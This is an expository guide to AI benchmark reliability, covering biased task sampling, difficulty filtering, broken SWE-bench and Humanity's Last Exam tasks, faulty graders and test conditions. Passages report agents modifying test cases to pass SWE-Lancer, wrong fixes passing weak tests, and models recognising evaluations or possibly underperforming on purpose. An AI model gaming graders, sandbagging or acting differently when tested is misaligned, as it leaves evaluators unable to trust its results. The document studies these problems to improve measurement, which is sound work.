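The model will score 62.5%, which is 12.5 points too high. A simple random sample of 16 tasks has a standard error of 0.5/√16, also 12.5 points, so the 400 tasks give an estimate about as accurate as 16 random ones would. But the usual formula would give the benchmark a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% interval of about 58% to 67%, which excludes the true value of 50%.

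A correlation of 0.005 is larger than it sounds because, as Meng shows, the possible range is narrow when the sample is a tiny part of the population. Here the maximum is 0.02, which would occur if the model could solve all 400 tasks. A correlation of 0.005 means that 250 of the 400 are solvable, so a solvable task was about 1.7 times as likely to be selected as an unsolvable one. A modest preference for clear, easily checked problems could produce that difference. Selecting tasks because current models fail them pushes the correlation in the negative direction.

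Drawing 4,000 tasks with the same preference for solvable ones would still give a score of about 62.5%, but with a narrower, more misleading interval. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that more attempts at each task wouldn't correct the error either.

Meng's example was the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a voting preference and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would predict Trump's vote share no better than a random sample of about 400.

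Boyd and colleagues found a similar loss in records of common heather in Britain. Volunteers had surveyed 19,419 of the country's 229,772 one-kilometer squares and found heather in 21.3% of them, while the best estimate for all squares was 29.9%. The volunteers' sample was only as accurate as a random sample of 28 squares. Boyd and colleagues then simulated 1,000 random samples of 28 squares and 1,000 large biased samples. The 95% intervals from the random samples contained the true value 94.4% of the time, and those from the biased samples never did.

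The formula can't be used to correct a benchmark score, because calculating ρ requires outcomes for tasks outside the sample. Meng could calculate ρ for the election because the votes were eventually counted. A benchmark developer can at least try several plausible values and check whether the conclusion still holds.

Biased task selection may distort comparisons between models less than it distorts their individual scores. The gap between models A and B depends on the difference between their results on each task. If the selection favors tasks that are easy for both, each score could be 12.5 points too high and the gap still correct. But the gap will be wrong if the selection favors tasks that suit one model, for example if the benchmark is full of web bugs and one model is better at fixing them.

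### Testing random sampling on AI data

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested the effect of biased selection using PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated language models' responses from 1 to 100. They had all 68,371 ratings, so they could compare any sample with the full set.

Kawano and colleagues first drew deliberately biased samples. PRISM's participants had chosen a preferred response at each turn, and the researchers sampled preferred responses at 0.54 times the rate of the others. Preferred responses had an average rating of 81.7 and the others 54.1, so the samples made users look less satisfied than they were. When the samples contained 5% of the ratings, or about 3,400, the correlation between selection and rating had a magnitude of about 0.029. By Meng's formula, a sample of that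 size was only as informative as about 60 random ratings. The bias persisted in larger samples, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The researchers had set the bias to match that of a typical opt-in online survey panel, so the test was not extreme.

A language model used as a judge could not correct this bias. In prediction-powered inference, a judge predicts the rating of every response, and researchers then correct the average prediction using the responses that people rated. If those responses are a biased selection, the correction is biased too. The judge's scores in this study also did not reflect most of the difference that caused the bias. They differed by about 5 points between preferred and other responses, compared with 28 for the participants' own ratings.

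Random samples did much better. Kawano and colleagues took 9,324 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and sorted them into 34 types. They drew a random tenth of each type, about 27 questions, and used them to estimate the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on that type. Over 100 repetitions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time.

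The intervals were valid but wide, because there were only 27 questions. The typical error for one type of question was 8.2 points. The researchers reduced it to 5.9 by using data on how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and by using results from related types in each type's estimate.

Some developers instead pick a small set of questions and use a statistical model to predict the full score from the answers. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt in which no such method consistently beat a random subset when the AI model being tested was more accurate than those used to build the predictor. Developers usually want to test these more accurate models.

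The leaderboard result applies only to sampling from an existing benchmark. A random tenth of the benchmark's questions represents the rest, but if the questions were badly chosen, the sample has the same problem.

### Deliberately unrepresentative benchmarks

A benchmark's tasks only need to represent the work its claim covers. *JobBench* (2026) objects to choosing tasks by economic value alone, which it associates with replacing workers. It starts from a survey of more than 1,500 workers about which duties they would like AI to take over, and has 130 tasks for 35 occupations where that wish was strong and the economic stakes were high. Its score is evidence about work that people want to hand over, but would be a poor guide to the economy as a whole.

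A skewed sample is most justified when testing for rare, dangerous abilities. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests to a model seek help with something like making a pathogen. A simple random sample of 400 requests would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them. An evaluator could instead put the dangerous requests in their own stratum and draw 200 of them, plus 200 of the others. If the model gave real help with 20 of the 200 dangerous requests, the evaluator would estimate that it helps with 10% of such requests, or about 100 in the full million.

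*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for testing whether agents are trustworthy. It divides situations by features such as task type and the severity of consequences, then samples both everyday work and rare failures that would do great harm. Incident reports and collections of known attacks can supply the rare cases. To calculate an overall rate, an evaluator must also know how common each kind of case is in actual use, and incident reports alone rarely provide that.

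Some safety claims are about whether a model can do something, not how often it does. For example, one clear success shows that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, so evaluators should choose the tasks most likely to reveal that ability. Failure on all of them is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded on a different task or with better tools.

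## Filtering tasks and checking that they can be solved and graded

Benchmark builders rarely keep every task they collect. Many run current models on the candidate tasks and keep only those the models fail, because a task that every model solves can't show which model is better. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) filtered the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* this way because the best models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, which left little room to measure improvement.

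Keeping only the tasks that a given model fails makes a test harder, but it also distorts the scores. It puts that model at a disadvantage and increases the proportion of unsolvable tasks.

### Bad luck on the filtering run

Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate tasks. The model used as a filter has an 80% chance of solving each task in one half of the pool and a 20% chance in the other half. The builder runs it once and keeps whatever it fails, which will be about 100 of the easier tasks and 400 of the harder ones. On these 500 tasks the model has so far scored zero, but if the builder runs it again, its expected score is

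(100 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.2)/500 = 160/500 = 32%

The model scores 32 points higher without having improved, because it failed some of the easier tasks through bad luck that doesn't repeat. This is called regression to the mean. Cases selected for an extreme result that was partly due to chance tend to be closer to average the next time. Anyone who used the initial score of zero as a baseline would mistake the 32 points for progress.

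Now suppose a second model also solves half of the original pool, but its failures are unrelated to those of the first. It is just as likely to solve a task the first model failed as any other, so it scores 50% on the filtered benchmark. That is 18 points above the first model, although the two are equally able. Real models have many failures in common, so the gap will usually be smaller. It will probably be smallest for models that resemble the one used for filtering, such as a later version from the same developer, because filtering lowers their scores too.

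Running the filter more often solves the problem of easier tasks getting through, but it widens the gap between the two models. If the builder keeps only tasks that the first model fails three times in a row, about 4 easier tasks and 256 harder ones remain, and the model's expected score on a rerun falls to 21%. The second model still scores 50%, so the gap grows to 29 points.

### Broken tasks among the failures

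A task can be impossible because its official answer is wrong, because its description leaves out something essential, or because the grading rejects good work. Models fail such tasks however capable they are. Suppose that 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are broken in this way and the other 450 are sound.

| Sound tasks solved | Sound tasks failed | Broken tasks failed | Broken share of failures | Score |
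| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 180 | 50 | 22% | 54% |
| 90% | 45 | 50 | 53% | 81% |

Both rows use the same benchmark, but the better model fails fewer of the solvable tasks, so broken tasks make up a larger share of its failures. A builder who kept only the tasks that the stronger model failed would have 95 tasks, more than half of them impossible. A perfect model would score 47% on that benchmark, and the builder might well conclude that the tasks were very hard.

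### How SWE-bench works

The best evidence on broken tasks comes from SWE-bench, a family of programming benchmarks that resembles the bug-fixing test in the running example. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the original 2023 benchmark works. Each task starts from a resolved issue (a bug report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The builders paired each issue with its pull request, the code changes a programmer had submitted to resolve it.

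As in the running example, the model works from the issue and the old code, and hidden tests check whether its change resolves the issue. The change must also pass a second set of hidden tests, which the code passed both before and after the real fix. This second set catches changes that break something else.

This design lets builders produce tasks cheaply from work programmers have already done. But the programmers wrote those tests to check one fix rather than every possible fix. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500, which it released as SWE-bench Verified.

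### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged.

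They found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests were too strict, requiring implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. In 26, the tests were too broad, checking for behavior that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

One task with overly strict tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make a diagram generator take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The original programmer's solution added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue describing the task, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails at the import, before the tests check whether its solution works.

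A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has tests that cover more than its description. The original pull request fixed three issues with one function, and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description includes only one. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure is the share of flawed tasks among the 138 that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench Verified because o3 struggled with them. Flawed tasks are more common among those a model fails, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which is probably an underestimate because nobody reaudited the other 362.

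If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best one was already at 80.9%. That limit is not quite firm, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, apparently because it had memorized details of the original fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer and more realistic tasks.

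### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation did not last the year. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published later in 2026, reports an audit with a different design. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for the tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways:

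- AI agents inspected each task several times. They could read the repository and run the tests, which helped them separate real gaps in a description from details that a programmer could work out from nearby code. A researcher made the final judgment. This route found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming an opinion from the description, the tests and the original fix before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

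OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. On the forum page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who independently audited the whole set reports a somewhat lower figure, with 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. Some were unsolvable because the tests required the exact class names that the original programmer had chosen.

Models can pass some of the broken tasks. If 30% of tasks were impossible, no model could have reached 80.3%. One reason is that some tasks had tests that covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete work could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The engineers found other main flaws in a further 24.7%, so the best model must have passed some of those tasks too, perhaps by guessing or remembering the unstated requirement. Dividing a published score by 0.7 to correct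 for broken tasks would therefore give a meaningless number (115% for the best model).

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, contributed by specialists. To filter out questions that models could already answer, Phan and colleagues ran several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, on each question that a contributor tried to submit. Every model had to fail a question with an exact answer, but one was allowed to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed. About 70,000 submission attempts produced 13,000 questions for human review.

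The filter models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% when the organizers later ran them on the finished exam. Some of that is regression to the mean, and some comes from the allowance for lucky guesses. The rise is far smaller than in the calculation above, presumably because the models had missed most of the questions through lack of ability rather than bad luck.

Wrong official answers are a more serious problem. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will appear to fail, so the question passes the filter. If just 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and all of them passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 remaining questions, or 27%. Reviewers were supposed to remove them, but did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

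Later checks found error rates of roughly that size. Phan and colleagues' own audit found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for science, estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis of the published literature. The 18% and 29% figures cover slightly different subjects, and neither is exact because experts at this level often disagree about what counts as wrong.

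Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts then weighed all the evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the fixable ones, which produced 1,143 revised questions, and the remaining 689 were marked uncertain. The 73% of questions that were not accepted unchanged did not necessarily have incorrect answers, because reviewers accepted a question only if they saw no serious ambiguity, and some of the defects they recorded were faults of notation.

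The average accuracy of eight models rose by 7 to 10 points on the revised exam, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. Model attempts were used to help identify faulty questions, which could have raised the scores a little, but gains that large suggest that many of the "failures" were correct answers marked wrong. Zhai and colleagues also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the problem or answer, so confidence is useful for deciding which questions to recheck.

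### Graders that accept wrong or empty work

An audit that looks only at failures will miss errors in a model's favor. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collects many of these errors. The simplest is in the airline section of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the agent should refuse them. The grader counted an empty response as a refusal, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

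Zhu and colleagues classify such faults by two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. The τ-bench case violates task validity, because the empty agent "succeeded" without knowing any airline rules. A wrong bug fix that passes its tests violates outcome validity.

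They turned the conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also has a part on reporting, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in what they reported. The checks on outcomes depend on how a benchmark grades its answers:

| Grading method | How an agent could pass without doing the task | What to check |
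| --- | --- | --- |
| Search the response for the right answer | List every possible answer | A list of guesses doesn't pass |
| Run tests on the agent's code | Handle only the cases in the tests | People have verified the tests, which exercise most of the relevant code |
| Compare the code with a reference on random inputs | Match it only on inputs that reveal nothing | The inputs affect the output |
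| Compare the final state of a database | Make a trivial change, or none | The correct state is too complex to reach by accident |
| Have a language model judge the response | Write text that misleads the judge | The judge agrees with people and resists manipulation |

KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, but its random test inputs can miss errors. For example, a common operation called ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so if all the test inputs happened to be negative, a program that always output zero would look correct. Zhu and colleagues found that poor test coverage of this general kind overstated agents' success on KernelBench by 31 percentage points. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without finishing any of the jobs. In the conference talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous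 Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu attributes this to agents being able to modify the test cases.

SWE-bench Verified has this fault too, in addition to unfairly rejecting some solutions. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of its tasks without a correct fix. Adding stronger tests changed 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard. OpenAI's audit was not designed to find these cases, because it examined tasks that o3 often failed, and tasks with weak tests are easy to pass.

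### Correcting a score for grading errors

If both kinds of grading error are known, simple algebra can correct for them. Let θ be the true success rate, s the chance that the grader accepts correct work, and α the chance that it accepts incorrect work. The reported score is

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (r − α)/(s − α)

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives this for human reviewers who make mistakes, but it applies equally to automated tests. Suppose the tests in the bug-fixing benchmark accept 90% of correct repairs and 10% of incorrect ones. Model A's 62% then becomes (0.62 − 0.10)/0.80 = 65%, and model B's 58% becomes 60%. The grading errors shrank the gap between the models from five points to four, and even a perfect model would score only 90%.

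The correction assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates for both models. That assumption fails if one model has learned to write code that satisfies weak tests, or if one tends to choose the same function names as the original programmers. The errors can then create a gap between the models' scores or reverse one, and the only remedy is to measure the error rates separately for each model.

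### A checking procedure

Two runs that need no AI model should come first. The reference solution should pass every task, and an agent that does nothing should fail every task except those where doing nothing is right. The second run would have exposed the problem with τ-bench in minutes. The first run can miss overly strict tests, such as the Pylint ones, because they still accept the original fix.

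After that, several people should review each task independently and write down their judgments before seeing anyone else's. Disagreements should go to a further reviewer. Three engineers reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and still let through at least 82 with serious flaws, so reviewers should also look at real attempts at each task. It is hard to think of every correct solution, and much easier to notice an unfair test when a sensible solution has just failed it.

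AI agents can do much of this inspection. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) used them to build a benchmark from 13 less common programming languages, where good tasks are too scarce to throw away. One model attempts a task, another judges whether any failure came from the model or the task, and a third repairs the task's description or tests. The judge also checks whether solutions that pass are correct. Repairing tasks also helps avoid the bias toward small code changes that comes from keeping only tasks with clear descriptions and unambiguous tests.

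Three different judge models had to approve each task. The team then rechecked 237 of the accepted tasks against 5,688 stored attempts, using people and newer models, and had to drop 35 (15%). The judge models evidently miss problems, so their approval can't replace a final human check.

The tasks for that check should be a random sample that includes both passes and failures. Suppose reviewers examine 50 of model A's 248 passing repairs and 50 of its 152 failing ones, and find that 3 of the passing repairs are wrong and 15 of the failing ones are right. At those rates, about 15 of the 248 passes should have been failures, and about 46 of the 152 failures should have been passes. The corrected total is 248 − 15 + 46 = 279 of 400, or 70%. Reviewers who had examined only failures would have estimated 73%.

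The sample should be fixed before the review begins, so that nobody can influence which items are chosen. *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark that tests models with misleading context, used a review sample of 150 items that was fixed in advance without using any model's responses. Two people reviewed each item, and the only objection came from one reviewer, about one item. However, the check was limited because the reviewers belonged to the research group that built the benchmark and assumed that the source facts were correct.

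A benchmark may contain faulty tasks even if reviewers find none in a sample. If they find no faults in n randomly chosen tasks, the 95% upper limit on the true fault rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 5.8% for 50 tasks. *VeRA* (2026) reports a limit of 1.4% for new variants of existing mathematics problems, after experts found no errors in 209 generated variants. These variants came from 149 families, and variants in a family share the program that computes their answers. Counting each family only once raises the limit to 2.0%.

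Benchmark builders who filter for difficulty should leave the filter models out of the ranking, or at least mark their scores. Dobrovolskii and colleagues used Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model from Alibaba, to remove most of the tasks that it solved in all three attempts. That model scored 42.7% in their results, behind GLM-5.3-Flash at 48.2%. The filter was mild, but it could explain some of the gap. Other models in the ranking had helped to judge and repair the tasks, which may have given them a small advantage because the repairs clarified points those models had misunderstood.

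Readers can account for these choices only if builders publish them. Some builders now report their results on Zhu and colleagues' checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does this and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes a stricter norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score is probably the most useful part for someone choosing between two models, if the builders picked the subset before seeing how it changed the ranking.

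## Setting the conditions of the test

A model's score depends on the conditions of the test, even when the tasks are sound and the grading is accurate. In the running example, both models had an hour and ten retries for each bug, in the same harness. Their scores could have been different if the testers had reworded the bug reports, asked for answers in another format, supplied different tools, allowed only one attempt, or tightened the limits on time or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The computer's memory and the choice of grader can also change a score, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give rough estimates of most of these effects, and several are larger than the four-point difference between models A and B.

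### What the request says

Benchmark builders usually describe a bug more fully than programmers do in practice. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that programmers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It found that 88% of the real requests, but only 7% of the benchmark descriptions, stated just the problem, sometimes with incidental details such as a link.

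To measure the effect on scores, they used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 381 of the benchmark descriptions to resemble real requests. Seven models attempted both versions three times in the same harness. All seven scored lower on the realistic version, by 4.0 to 8.0 points (6.4 on average). Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, although it was only half a point ahead of the model in third.

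Missing information explains most of the drop. When Kim and colleagues made the language casual but kept all the information, success on bug fixes changed by 0.0 points on average. When they left out the desired behavior, success fell by 8.0 points. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug or the details of the user's system made no measurable difference. Some of the 8.0-point drop may reflect unfair grading, because the tests can still check for behavior that the shortened request no longer mentions. The experiment also did not let the agent ask the user what was wanted, as a real agent could.

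Wording seems to matter more in other kinds of work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and handle files. They gave the agents five paraphrases of each task. Separately, they made tools fail at random and changed the names and data formats the tools used. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or changed, but paraphrasing affected some models much more than others.

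### Correct answers that the grader misses

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from poor grading. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the labels on the answer options. They compared traditional scoring rules with a language model that judged whether each response matched the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional rule ignores the model's written response and uses the option to which the model assigns the highest probability.

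On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under that rule, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with the rule and half a point with the language-model judge. For the four open models in the study, switching to the judge raised the average correlation between rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

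A language-model judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions produced rankings as stable as the judge's (both correlations were 0.96). The problem was rules that could not recognize a correct answer in an unexpected form.

However, better grading did not remove all the sensitivity. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. When people checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of those questions, the 12 templates led to the same verdict on only 52%. The gains and losses mostly canceled out in the average. Poor answer extraction also cannot explain the drop in RealSWE, because the grader there runs the agent's code.

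A grader's prompt needs the same check. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer reviewers, paraphrased the prompts it uses to extract the flaws a reviewer lists. The new extractions overlapped with the originals by 0.75, while two runs of the original prompts overlapped by 0.68. Paraphrasing therefore changed the extractions no more than rerunning the original prompts did. Without the rerun for comparison, readers might have attributed the differences to the new wording.

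### The harness

Many researchers call the harness a scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on websites, they compared a browser-automation harness called BrowserUse with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Claude models did better in BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so testing with only one harness would have favored one company's models.

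Harnesses also differ greatly in cost. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 to test and Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577, yet their accuracy differed by only two points. Specialized harnesses beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

A harness's instructions can also conflict with the benchmark's. AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, tells agents to return a blank if they can't find the answer. One harness told them to return an answer anyway and set a flag to "false". Some models explained why they were abstaining, which counted as an answer and lowered their scores. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this by reading the logs, since it wasn't visible from the scores alone.

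### Hardware, time and tokens

The memory of the computer a coding agent works on can limit what the agent does. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six settings for computing resources. The strictest setting stopped a task the moment it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. The model scored 6 points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting.

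Up to three times the recommended level, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%. The score barely changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6 points. The agents could now use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models began by installing such packages and, under a tight memory limit, ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch. Such a limit therefore favors models that choose methods needing little memory.

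The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory added 1.54 points. It recommends that benchmark builders specify a guaranteed allocation and a higher cutoff, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. It also advises readers to be skeptical of leads of less than 3 points until they know the settings matched.

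Terminal-Bench 4.0 used this method to set a limit of eight hours for every task, which the leading models rarely exceed. Token limits still cause some failures. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded its maximum output. It might have scored higher if the testers had turned on a setting that allows longer outputs.

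A larger budget doesn't guarantee a better result. Kapoor and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before answering) in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. That is close to the 18 expected by chance if effort made no difference, so the result is better evidence that higher effort helps little on average than that it does harm. Testers who want a model's best score should try several settings.

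### Attempts and repeated runs

Two models with the same average score on a single attempt can score differently when the test allows several. Suppose model C always solves the same 60% of tasks, and model D has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both average 60% on a single run. If the tester allows three attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, C still scores 60%, but D scores 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%. If all three attempts must succeed, D scores 0.6³ ≈ 22%. Researchers call the first rule pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts.

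Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a consistency score:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent solves task t. Model C's consistency is 1, and model D's, over many runs, is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. In tests with five runs per task, consistency was low across all 15 models and had improved much less than accuracy. The single-attempt score suits a programmer who will accept the agent's first answer, pass@k suits one who can recognize a correct repair among several, and pass^k suits an unattended system that has to work every time.

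Even an average over hundreds of tasks changes from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to make a model always choose its most probable next token.

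### Models that recognize a test

A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use, just as a person may drive more carefully with an examiner in the car. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognize tests. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, then asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from. A transcript's score was the share of answers that said "evaluation". The probability that a random evaluation transcript would score higher than a random real one (the AUC) ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across the models; guessing would give 0.5. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

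The source of the transcripts can distort this measurement. In a separate experiment, all six models tested rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variance in scores. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using real transcripts from the same family as the model under test. Their method also assumes that models answer honestly, and it shows only what a model can recognize when asked.

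The evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behavior. The measured bias fell greatly in almost all the models. But such a note is a much stronger cue than most tests contain, and without it most models showed little clear sign of knowing they were being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

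Evaluation awareness is probably a greater threat to tests of honesty or obedience than to the bug-fixing benchmark, because a model would fix the bug whether it was trying to look good or to be useful. It could still matter if a model deliberately underperformed or looked for a way to cheat the grader. Testers can add a note to a random half of the tasks saying that the task is a test, then compare the results. A difference would show that the model responds to being told about the test, but finding none would be weaker evidence that awareness has no effect, since the model may have recognized the test even without the note.

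### Identical conditions or the best for each model

Since models respond differently to the same harness, testers have to decide whether to give every model identical conditions or to find the best conditions for each. Suppose models A and B had these scores in two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Model B | 58% | 65% | 65% |

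Under identical conditions, model A scores four points higher than model B in harness 1, and model B scores five points higher in harness 2. When each model uses its best harness, model B scores three points higher. All three results are correct, but the first two support claims about performance in a particular harness, while the third supports a claim about each model's best performance.

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide that addresses this choice, AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft has four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization. Comparability and performance optimization can conflict, because adapting a prompt to one model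 makes the comparison less uniform. The Princeton researchers wanted to add reliability as a fifth principle, with repeated runs as a basic requirement.

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft. It separates how models produce answers from how testers grade them. It says testers should always use the same grading criteria and graders for every model. They should also keep prompts and other settings the same if they want to compare models under those settings, but they may adapt them to find out what each model can do. The guidance is mainly about tests without agents, but it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

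| Conditions | Claim they support | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One harness and budget for all models | A beats B in this setup | The setup may suit one model better |
| Best conditions found for each model | A can do more than B when skilled users set them up | Testers may have worked harder on one model |
| The buyer's own tools and limits | A will serve this buyer better | The result may not hold for other buyers |
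| Several harnesses, each used with every model | A is usually better in harnesses like these | The test costs more |

The second approach is essential for claiming that a model lacks some dangerous ability, since failure in a poor harness would be weak evidence. The third approach treats the model and harness as one product. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, therefore reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of model and agent tool.

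Testers who optimize the conditions need to do so on tasks that aren't used for the final score. As a starting point, the network suggests examining two to five tasks by hand, tuning on 70% to 80% of the rest and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. Reserving only 100 of the bug-fixing benchmark's 400 tasks for that score would raise model A's standard error from 2.4 points to at least 4.9. Tuning on bugs from other repositories would avoid most of that increase. The testers should also give each model the same number of trials or the same tuning budget, and record the settings they rejected.

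### Using generalizability theory to plan a test

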